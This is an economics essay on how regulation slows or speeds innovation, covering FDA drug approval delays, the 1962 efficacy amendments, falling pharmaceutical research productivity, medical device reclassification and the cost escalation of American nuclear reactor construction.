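The approval queue is mostly a parallel review, because a company and its rivals can start on the next compound while the agency studies the last one. A steady queue of 27 months instead of 7 therefore delays every drug by 20 months, which is a level effect.

A growing wait, unlike a constant one, slows the rate of approvals. Between about 1960 and 1987, the typical wait grew from 7 months to 29, or by about 0.8 months a year. Drugs submitted a year apart therefore won approval nearly thirteen months apart, and approvals arrived about 6 percent more slowly than applications. An economist with data from only those years could have mistaken the growing wait for a growth-rate effect. When the wait shortened in the 1990s, approvals came faster than applications and patients regained most of the lost time.

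Waiting for approval is harder on a start-up with a single product, which may need the income from that product to pay for the next one. In that case, the start-up can't begin work on the next product until the first is approved. Large firms with many drugs in development can fund new work from existing sales.

### Patent life lost to waiting

Even a constant approval delay can reduce research if it makes new drugs less profitable. A patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file for one when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. Each year of testing or review therefore uses up a year of the monopoly that was supposed to pay for the research.

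*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies this effect in cancer, where the length of a trial depends on how long patients live, because a company usually has to show that its drug extends survival to win approval. A private firm funded a trial for metastatic prostate cancer that followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The government's National Cancer Institute funded a trial for localized prostate cancer that followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

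"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research? Evidence from Cancer Clinical Trials" sorted cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups and counted the trials open to patients in each group from 1973 to 2011. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. Metastatic cancers, which about 10 percent of patients survived for five years, had nearly 12,000 trials, while localized cancers, which about 70 percent survived, had about 6,000. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the number of patients changed the results little.

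Budish and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether early cancers had fewer trials because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating them. The first used leukemias and lymphomas, for which the agency accepts substitute measures such as blood cell counts in place of survival, so trials can be short even if patients live for years. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Blood cancers with poor survival, where substitute measures save little time, had about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival, so blood cancers do not seem to have been easier to study in general.

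The second test compared publicly and privately funded trials. The number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 percent for each ten-point rise in the survival rate, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 percent. Governments also prefer quick projects, so this gap is the better measure of how far private incentives skew research. Essentially all trials that took longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor had public funding.

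Budish and colleagues estimated that each year cut from the time between invention and sale raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. They also estimated that Americans who developed cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of longer delays. They could not separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers and shareholders.

Trials cause most of the delay in these cases, and the queue for approval only a small part. If a month in the queue discourages research as much as a month of trials, the fall in the median wait from 27 months to 12 would have raised research investment by 9 to 29 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because firms that avoid slow projects may fund quick ones instead. Total research may then fall by less than the comparison between cancers implies. Since 1984, American law has also let companies extend a drug's patent by up to five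 years to recover time lost in testing and review.

European law gives no such extension for medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) describes a model in which a three-year extension for the highest-risk devices would raise development work aimed at the European market by about 13 percent, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions.

Lost patent life reduces research effort by a roughly constant share, so it acts as a proportional burden. With φ below 1, as in most of the estimates that Jones reviews, the result is still a level effect, but it comes on top of the effect of the approval delay. The drugs lost this way are also harder to count than late ones, because nobody ever submits them for approval.

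### The first product of a new kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to the FDA waits 7.2 months (34 percent) longer than the companies that follow it, or about 28 months instead of 21. She estimated that for a high-risk device, a delay of that length costs the company at least 7 percent of what it spends to bring the device to market.

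The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. A more likely cause is that the agency has not yet decided what evidence to ask for. Stern suggests that the agency could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance sooner, according to the Smith School of Business article *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. The delay also makes small companies less likely to go first. Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when the agency moved some devices to lighter review, smaller and less experienced firms responded most strongly.

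The first company to develop a drug for a disease usually waits less time for approval. Carpenter and colleagues studied 766 drugs and found that the agency favoured early treatments for a disease and companies it already knew. They argued that approving a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation in a way that even a quick recall cannot repair. Reviewers therefore have reason to wait for more information, particularly about a company they don't know. Pressure from patients encourages faster approval, and it is strongest when no treatment exists. After the agency approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987, campaigning and fundraising waned, and the next AIDS drugs took longer to approve even though some were arguably better.

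A longer wait for pioneers could do more harm than the same wait spread over everyone. A company planning a similar device may hold back until it learns from the first approval what the agency will require, so the pioneer's extra months could also delay the next generation, as in a blocking review. But the delay Stern found is seven months, and it would slow long-run growth only if it recurred with every generation. It shouldn't recur for improvements to a device that the agency already understands.

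### Faster reviews in 2020 and since 2025

Reviews can be much shorter if the agency puts enough people on them. In December 2020 the FDA authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the companies applied. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concluded that the accelerated vaccine approvals of 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" because they improved health and changed the course of the wider economy. He also argued that the usual estimates understate the harm from waiting, because patients turn to unproven treatments in the meantime. Few drugs are as valuable as a vaccine in a pandemic, so we can infer little about ordinary reviews from this estimate. But it shows that even a delay that doesn't affect the growth rate can cause very large losses.

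In June 2025 the FDA announced a pilot program that aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. Companies received rolling review and more contact with staff. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the agency awarded 22 vouchers under the program and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months ahead of the usual schedule. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Others suspected that the program favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for instance on prices.

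The agency has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, but the health department denies this. The results provide little evidence about innovation, because the voucher holders had chosen their drugs years before the program existed. Companies would change their research decisions only if they expected fast reviews to last.

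Ordinary reviews may soon slow down. The FDA had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a wave of layoffs and early retirements the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If the staff shortage lengthens the queue, approvals will arrive more slowly than applications until the queue stops growing.

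## The cost of proof: drug trials and the rising price of new drugs

The wait at the FDA is short compared with the years a company spends collecting evidence for its application. In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which set out what that evidence must show. Senator Estes Kefauver had wanted to lower drug prices and tighten government control of the industry, but his bill lacked support in the Senate. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, recounts that after the thalidomide disaster both houses passed a rewritten version, which focused on safety and efficacy and dropped most of the price-competition measures.

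Before the amendments, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days. It could also give drugs labeled as experimental to any qualified investigator. The amendments required companies to prove efficacy, which greatly increased the number of tests. Since 1962 a company has also had to send the FDA animal test results and a plan for the human trials before testing a drug on people. Congress also abolished automatic approval and gave the agency power over advertising claims.

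Far fewer new drugs reached the American market after the law. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound had not been on the market before.

| Period | New drugs | Average yearly sales per new drug in its first three years | New drugs' share of all prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|---|
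| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% |

The cost of developing a new drug also rose, by one estimate from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. Longer waits for review explain part of the fall in the number of new drugs, but the waits had largely stopped growing by 1967 and the number stayed low.

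### Peltzman's estimate

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the amendments' effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He assumed that companies develop new drugs in response to demand, after a delay. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation relating the number of new drugs to measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then used later values of those measures to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments. Far fewer appeared, and he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

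Peltzman weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He estimated that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. A year later, in a line Mulligan quotes, he wrote that the losses from ineffective or hastily marketed drugs seemed "trivial compared to gains from innovation".

The gap in Peltzman's calculation includes the effects of everything that changed after 1962 except demand. As Grabowski and colleagues objected, his equation has no term for anything that might have made drugs harder to discover or companies more reluctant to look for them.

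### Other explanations for the fall

The evidence mostly contradicts FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt's 1974 argument that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years, which would mean that the 1962 law had kept out only marginal ones. Most academic rankings of new drugs, and at least one by the FDA, show a marked decline in the important ones. Peltzman collected ratings from hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association, and found that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. Even if the law had removed every ineffective drug from the 1957–61 total of 233, it would have removed at most 23.

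Sales figures also count against Schmidt's argument. If the law had screened out weak drugs, the remaining new drugs should have sold unusually well. But the average new drug took about 0.09 percent of the prescription market in 1957–61, the same in 1962–66, and 0.07 percent in 1967–71. Sales per drug rose only because the whole market was growing.

Schmidt also argued that researchers were running out of opportunities. The previous generation had found antibiotics, diuretics and antipsychotics, and scientists understood the remaining diseases least. He pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in England, France and Germany, where the rules were looser. But American companies supplied those markets too. In Britain, a drop in American discoveries accounted for much of the fall, so the American law may have caused part of the decline abroad.

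In 1972 the economist Martin Baily tried to separate the law's effect from the depletion of opportunities. He related the number of new drugs to research spending about five years earlier. To capture the law's effect, he let the return on that spending change once, in 1962. To capture depletion, he let the return fall as the number of recent discoveries rose. With data from 1954 to 1969, he found that both mattered and that the law had multiplied the spending needed per new drug by 3.8. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the depletion effect vanished and the law's coefficient implied a nearly tenfold increase. The estimates changed so much because Baily's measure of depletion was poor, and the on-off variable for the law picked up whatever decline that measure missed.

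The thalidomide disaster itself might have reduced innovation. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that it made doctors warier of new drugs and companies warier of selling them, and that the number of new drugs would have dropped even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly added that safety tests had become more sophisticated and more expensive, and that companies would have adopted them anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

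### Britain as a comparison

To address all these explanations at once, Grabowski and colleagues needed a country with the same science and the same thalidomide scare but lighter rules. Britain, where thalidomide had done direct harm, introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. Until then, companies could choose whether to submit their trial plans. The researchers measured productivity as the number of new drugs discovered in each country's laboratories and sold in that country, per dollar of research spending five years earlier. Counting only drugs discovered at home reduces the influence of the American law on the British figures.

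| Period | United States (1966–70 = 100) | Britain (1966–70 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–1966 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–1970 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–1974 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened in the United States without the amendments, they roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

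Grabowski and colleagues checked this with a regression on American data from 1954 to 1974:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

Here N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending, and D is 0 until 1961 and 1 afterwards. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years since. The last coefficient is fixed at the British rate of decline, 15 percent a year, and the rest are estimated. The coefficient on D implies that the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. Other versions, which allowed for longer development times or replaced D with the FDA's average approval time, gave factors between 1.8 and 2.3.

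The equation can also distinguish a level effect on research productivity from a growth-rate effect, because D is a one-time step and the T terms are slopes. When Grabowski and colleagues let the American data determine the slope after 1960, productivity declined by about 9 percent a year, compared with 10 percent before 1960. On these estimates, the law cut research productivity once and left its rate of decline almost unchanged. However, the slope before 1960 comes from only seven years of data and is not statistically significant at the usual level, so the estimates could have missed a considerable change in slope.

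The factor of about two is probably an underestimate. It is based on the assumption that regulation caused none of the British decline, although Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and its companies designed many drugs with American buyers in mind. But the British comparison has only two years of data from before the law. If 1960 and 1961 were unusually good years for American laboratories, the estimate is too high.

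British productivity fell by 58 percent between 1966–70 and 1970–74, around the time that Britain began to require proof of efficacy, while American productivity fell by 26 percent. The law can account for only a modest part of the British fall, because a decline of 15 percent a year would have lowered productivity by about 45 percent over those four years anyway.

Comparisons between countries also depend on which diseases their laboratories work on. In later decades European research appeared more productive than American research. *The Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D*, a study that drug companies partly funded, found that the gap disappeared once it adjusted for the riskier projects Americans took on.

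### Sixty years of falling research productivity

The decline of the 1960s was part of a much longer one. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years, falling roughly a hundredfold overall. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's Law" in 2012, reversing the "Moore" of Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that many of the industry's research tools improved just as quickly over the same period. DNA sequencing, for example, became cheaper even faster than computing did.

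The 1962 amendments can account for only a small part of this hundredfold decline. Their effect, a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, is between an eighth and a fifth of the decline on a logarithmic scale. This is equivalent to moving the industry eight to eleven years further along a decline that was already under way.

Regulators could in principle have caused the rest of the trend by demanding more evidence every year. To produce the whole trend, they would have had to raise the cost of a new drug by about 8 percent a year for six decades. The timing does not support this explanation. Productivity was probably falling in the 1950s, before the amendments, and it fell by 15 percent a year in Britain in the 1960s, when there was no requirement to prove efficacy there. It also kept falling through the 1990s, when Congress was speeding up reviews.

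Scannell gives most weight to competition from cheap generic drugs. When a patent expires, copies often settle at around a tenth of the original price and work just as well. Generics have grown from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent now. A new blood pressure drug therefore has to beat a good, very cheap one, which takes more evidence for less expected profit. Companies move instead to diseases where earlier research has failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

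Laboratory models of disease, such as infected mice, have followed a similar course. The models that predicted well what would work in patients, like those for bacterial infections, led to effective drugs. Once those drugs became generics, companies had little reason to use the models again. The models still in commercial use are often ones that predict badly, and testing a hundred times as many compounds on them doesn't make up for this.

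Regulation is most plausible as a cause of rising drug costs where companies have given up productive methods. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients freely, in ways that would horrify people today, and the 1962 rules on human trials helped end this. But medical ethics was also changing, so some of these methods would probably have disappeared anyway.

A popular alternative explanation is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, object that this explanation is often circular, because its supporters measure how hard the remaining discoveries are by how unproductive research has become. It may also underrate how difficult the early discoveries were. Their objection is fair, though good models can also be used up, in the sense that nobody needs them any more.

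### The recovery since 2010

The downward trend ended around 2010, as the FDA began to approve more new drugs each year. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency approved 46 in 2025 and has averaged about 47 a year since 2016, ranging from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018. Companies also introduced about 47 new drugs a year in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but the modern figure includes biologics, which made up 12 of the 46 approvals in 2025 and which Grabowski and colleagues left out of the earlier count.

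Today's drugs tend to reach fewer patients. Half of 2025's new drugs treat rare diseases, defined as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. Scannell attributes much of the recovery to advances in genetics, which let researchers match a drug to patients who share the same genetic fault. Rare diseases with a simple genetic cause are also easier to model in the laboratory.

Lighter requirements may also have helped. More than half of the drugs approved between 1980 and 2022 used a special designation or a faster route to approval, and Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues credit these laws and rules with raising the number of approvals. In 2025, 33 of the 46 new drugs used at least one of the FDA's programs to speed up development or review. Because the same laws favour rare diseases, researchers cannot separate the effect of easier rules from that of better genetics using approval figures alone.

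Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market, for 20 of the largest companies, at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. The cost rose about 5.5 percent a year before adjustment for inflation, more slowly than the roughly 8 percent a year, after inflation, of Eroom's Law.

The level of costs is less certain than the trend. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. The first is a median of $985 million, based on public data on 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies. The second is an average of about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies.

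Large companies now expect a 7.0 percent return on their research, up from a low of 1.2 percent a few years ago. Average forecast peak sales per drug reached $598 million in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026). Without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, the return would be only 2.9 percent.

### Medical devices that moved to lighter rules

The evidence on the 1962 amendments comes from one law and two countries. Medical devices offer a cleaner test, because the FDA has eased the rules for some types of device and not others, at different dates. Class III devices, the riskiest, need approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a company $75 million on average. For Class II devices, a company usually has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. For most Class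 I devices, the company only has to register its factory. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young.

Rogers studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. The study leaves out types that the agency moved at a manufacturer's request. Patents for the excluded types jumped as soon as the FDA announced the change, which suggests that the companies had planned for it.

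Rogers compared the 12 types with three control groups: types with similar earlier patenting that the FDA never moved, types that treat similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved only after the study period. Over the ten years before the change, the reclassified devices and their matched controls followed similar trends. Afterwards, patents and new device submissions for the reclassified types rose by 140 to 337 percent more than for the controls, depending on the outcome and the control group. Before the change, each type usually had about eight patents and one submission a year. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* summarised an earlier version of the results as about 15 extra patents a year.

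Other inventors cited the new patents two to three times as often as earlier ones, and the stock market valued them at about twice as much. Rogers found no drop in patents for similar devices, so the gain does not seem to have come from inventors switching from neighbouring fields.

Submissions jumped at once, partly because companies had products ready to sell, some of them already on the market in Europe. Patents rose gradually and then stayed high, so the change must have produced new research as well as clearing a backlog. The flow of innovation moved to a higher level and stayed there, the reverse of what happened to new drugs after 1962. The flow of patents and new devices rose to between 2.4 and 4.4 times its old level, which is plausible given that the cost of approval fell by about two thirds.

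Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect. Patents rose by 62 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant against Rogers's preferred control group. A smaller response makes sense, because the companies had less to save on approval costs.

The FDA chose these devices because it judged them less dangerous than others in their class, so easing the rules for the rest of Class III might have quite different results. Fiedler doubts that the findings apply to those devices. A broad relaxation would also make device companies compete for the same engineers and investors, so the total gain would probably be smaller than these 12 cases suggest.

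The effect on patients is less clear. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved to Class II, but the preferred estimate shows a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler notes that the FDA's injury database accepted more kinds of reports during the 1990s, which makes injury counts before and after a change harder to compare. Rogers estimates that moving a device to Class II no longer adds risk once the device has been on the market for about 30 years, and more than 80 percent of Class III types are already older than that.

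### One fall or a continuing slowdown

The answer depends on the measure. The yearly number of new drugs fell once, by about two thirds within a decade, and did not recover until the 2010s. Munos (2009), who analysed about 1,200 drugs approved since 1950, described drug companies' output as essentially constant over the whole period, but an average over six decades can hide a steep drop and a slow recovery.

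But a constant number of new drugs each year adds a shrinking percentage to the stock of existing ones, and each new drug has required more research than the last. By both measures, the slowdown was continuous until about 2010. Neither measure shows that the law caused it, since both would look much the same in any industry where φ is below 1 and each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

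The law's own effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Doubling the cost of a new drug has the same effect as halving the research budget. With λ = 1, the stock of drug technology would eventually be 50 percent smaller than otherwise if φ = 0, or 21 percent smaller if φ = −2. This large level effect assumes that companies kept spending as much on research as they would have without the law, but a lower return should have led them to spend less. One estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite puts the return on drug research at 22.8 percent in the early 1960s and 6.6 percent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972.

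The American data from before and after 1962 show no sign that the gap kept widening, but the regression stops in 1974. Britain could no longer serve as a comparison once it also required proof of efficacy. If the FDA has quietly asked for more evidence each decade since, it would be hard to separate the added cost from the effects of generics and harder-to-treat diseases.

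## Rules that change during construction: nuclear power

American electric utilities that built nuclear reactors in the 1970s often learned of new safety requirements after they had poured the concrete, whereas a drug company starting a trial usually knows what evidence the FDA will want at the end. A change costs far more once construction is under way than during design, and the delay it causes gives regulators time to make further changes.

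### Two licences and the years between them

To build and run a reactor, a utility needed two licences from the Atomic Energy Commission or, from 1975, its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It first applied for a construction permit. The commission's staff studied the safety of the design and the plant's effect on the environment, an advisory committee also reviewed the application, and members of the public could challenge it at hearings. Before running the reactor, the utility needed an operating licence, which certified that the finished plant matched the design and was safe.

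By the late 1970s the permit review took about 30 months, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a report for the Congressional Budget Office. The whole process, from planning to completion, took 10 or 11 years, up from 6 or 7 a decade earlier.

The second licence gave the NRC a chance to ask for changes, known as backfits, to a nearly finished plant. The NRC's own rules required it to find that a backfit would provide "substantial additional protection". The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in the 1980s that NRC staff had not done the analysis needed to show this. Instead, they asked during the licence review whether a plant needed extra safety measures. The measures were not formally compulsory, but utilities usually installed them because arguing would have delayed the opening. Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay during construction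 added $10.6 million to the cost of a large reactor.

### From a new requirement to a cancelled order

A new requirement first forces a redesign. In the late 1970s, for example, new earthquake rules replaced simple pipe supports costing a few hundred dollars with shock-absorbing ones costing many thousands (Office of Technology Assessment, *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, 1984). Builders may then have to tear out finished work while other crews wait. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites interviews indicating that workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials were missing or crews got in each other's way.

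The delay then feeds on itself. Suppose a plant would take T₀ years to build under fixed rules, and each year of construction brings new requirements that add a years of work. The building time T is then T₀ + aT, so

T = T₀ / (1 − a)

A five-year project takes a little over six years if a is 0.2 and ten years if a is 0.5. The construction time grows without limit as a approaches 1.

Utilities' forecasts give a rough idea of how large *a* may have been. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) compared the "overnight" costs that utilities forecast at the start of construction with the actual ones. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost if it could be built instantly, without interest.

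| Construction began | Expected building time (months) | Actual building time | Expected cost per kilowatt (1982 dollars) | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 52 | 91 | $298 | $623 |
| 1968–69 | 55 | 107 | $361 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 59 | 132 | $404 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | 65 | 131 | $594 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 68 | 132 | $615 | $2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 74 | 112 | $794 | $2,132 |

If new requirements caused all of the delay, *a* was about 0.43 for the first group and 0.55 for the third. These figures are upper limits, since plants were late for other reasons too. The improvement in the last row is overstated because the sample leaves out plants due to open after 1986, which were the slowest.

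Delay also raises the interest bill, because a utility borrows to build and the plant earns nothing until it runs. In one Office of Technology Assessment example, with 7 percent inflation and 12 percent interest, an eight-year project costs 30 percent more in real terms than its overnight cost, and a twelve-year project costs 48 percent more. The extra four years raise the total real cost by about 14 percent, even if the builders do no extra work.

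As costs rose, utilities stopped ordering reactors, and they ordered none after 1978. They cancelled about 110 of the 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity they had ordered, and cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors ordered after 1975. Builders and suppliers then had no new plants on which to use what they had learned.

### Costs in seven countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) has the broadest data, with overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more mildly in many other countries, and fell steadily in South Korea. The paper concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

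Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out the interest on long projects. They also argued that the French figures, from the state audit office, omitted €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including these costs and the full interest raised the total for the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion. The South Korean figures came from the national utility, and no independent auditor had checked them. Outside South Korea, Koomey and his colleagues saw rising costs almost everywhere from the 1970s on.

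The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Costs rose in most countries, but at very different speeds, and leaving interest out of the cost figures does not explain the difference between the American and French increases.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the same data to calculate learning rates, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles. A rate of −94 percent means that cost nearly doubles.

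| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| South Korea | (not yet building) | 33% |

These rates are based on reactors built anywhere in the world. Based only on each country's own reactors, the later rate is −102 percent for the United States, −10 percent for France and 12 percent for South Korea.

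Lang calculated that if the early American learning rate had continued, a reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt instead of $3,881. This is hard to believe, because the early reactors included small demonstration plants and others sold at a price agreed in advance, which may not have matched the cost. Learning rates also can't separate the effect of experience from that of time. American capacity doubled several times in the few years when the rules tightened, so a steady yearly rise in costs would look like reversed learning.

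Lang dates the American reversal to reactors begun in the late 1960s, more than a decade before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. The rules of the 1970s could still have caused the reversal, because reactors begun in 1968 and 1969 took nine years on average to build, so their builders had to deal with most of those rules.

### Regulation, demand, interest and management

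Some utilities built nearly the same plant twice. Florida Power & Light's St. Lucie 2, finished in 1983, cost about 50 percent more in real terms than St. Lucie 1, finished in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than its Zion reactors, which it had finished a decade earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment says such pairs were meant to be identical except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. These pairs are the best evidence that new rules raised costs, although wages and prices in the nuclear industry also rose faster than inflation.

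Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of one standard reactor design into 61 items. They found that 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the plant itself. The cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of that increase to safety staff interfering with work on site, and the rest to design changes and to falling productivity for other reasons.

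Regulation's true share is probably larger than 30 percent, because Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the NRC's extra documentation requirements as research and development, and some design changes also had safety goals. But the containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so regulation's share for the whole plant could be quite different.

Electricity demand grew 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Ehrlich found that the longest delays, more than a year on average, came from weak demand and trouble raising money. Safety and environmental questions typically added six months, and public objections about another six. Regulatory reform could not have prevented about two-thirds of all delay. However, Ehrlich measured delay against each utility's own target date, which left out any extra time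 the utility had already planned for. The report appeared in the month of the Three Mile Island accident, before the rules that followed it.

Coal plants help separate these causes, because utilities built them with the same borrowed money for the same customers. Their building time barely changed, from 58 months to 60, so weak demand and high interest rates did not slow all construction. The real cost of a coal plant roughly tripled, and that of a nuclear plant more than quintupled. If nuclear costs would otherwise have risen as much as coal costs, causes specific to nuclear power raised them by a further factor of about 1.7. Coal plants also had to add pollution controls in these years, so the total effect of regulation may have been larger.

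High interest rates came too late to explain most of the increase in reactor costs. The inflation-adjusted interest rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. The Energy Information Administration traced about 75 percent of the rise in real costs to the land, labour, materials and equipment that went into each plant.

Construction costs depended heavily on management. Under the same regulator, Duke Power expected to pay $840 per kilowatt for its McGuire plant, while the Long Island Lighting Company expected to pay more than four times that for Shoreham. Utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35 percent less than those that hired outside managers, and only their costs fell with experience.

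Weak demand therefore explains why utilities stopped ordering reactors better than it explains why each one cost so much. Koomey and colleagues point out that about 40 percent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The high costs probably came mainly from changing rules and from poor management that made every change more expensive. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of the two. In 2004 the Energy Information Administration still reported only "qualitative agreement" on the list of causes.

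### Standard designs

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) argues that the American cost increase was a policy choice, since some other countries avoided it. Four American suppliers sold dozens of designs, so almost every plant was the first of its kind. South Korea froze a single design in 1984 and built it repeatedly, with one state-owned utility in charge.

If a strict rule stays the same, a builder can design a standard plant to meet it once and spread the engineering cost over every copy. Builders also get faster at meeting the rule. A milder rule that changes every year can cost more, because the builder has to redesign each copy. France built its reactors in series, and its costs rose much more slowly than those in the United States.

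Choosing a standard reactor is not enough if the rest of the plant keeps changing. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for each of the four most-built American designs as utilities built more plants. For three of the designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Ehrlich warned that standardisation would save time only if the government stopped ordering changes to approved designs. To do that, the government would have to accept that the technology was mature and its risks tolerable.

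### Faster licences since 2024

In 1989 the NRC began offering a single licence for both construction and operation. Companies announced applications for as many as 31 reactors in the 2000s, but by 2012 the commission had licensed only four, at two sites, and cheap natural gas and the Fukushima accident in Japan had discouraged the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The owners of one project, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The estimated cost of the other, Vogtle in Georgia, rose from $14 billion to $25 billion. The single licence had not restored the skills the industry had lost, and Vogtle's workers placed concrete at least eight times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

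Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make licensing cheaper and faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to set a strict threshold for requiring design changes after construction begins. In December 2025 the commission finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application. Reviews have become faster, but reactors take years to build, so it is too early to know whether construction will become cheaper.

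### When a cost increase becomes a lasting slowdown

When builders stop repeating what they have built, a level effect can become a growth-rate effect. If cost is proportional to x^−b, where x is the total capacity ever built, then cost falls at b times the growth rate of x. Lang's early American learning rate of 23 percent gives a b of about 0.38, so if x grows by 10 percent a year, cost falls by about 3.8 percent a year.

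Suppose a rule permanently halves the number of orders, but orders still grow at the old pace. Cost ends up 30 percent higher than it would have been but still falls by 3.8 percent a year, so the rule has only a level effect. If orders stop, x stops growing and cost stops falling until they resume, which took three decades in the United States.

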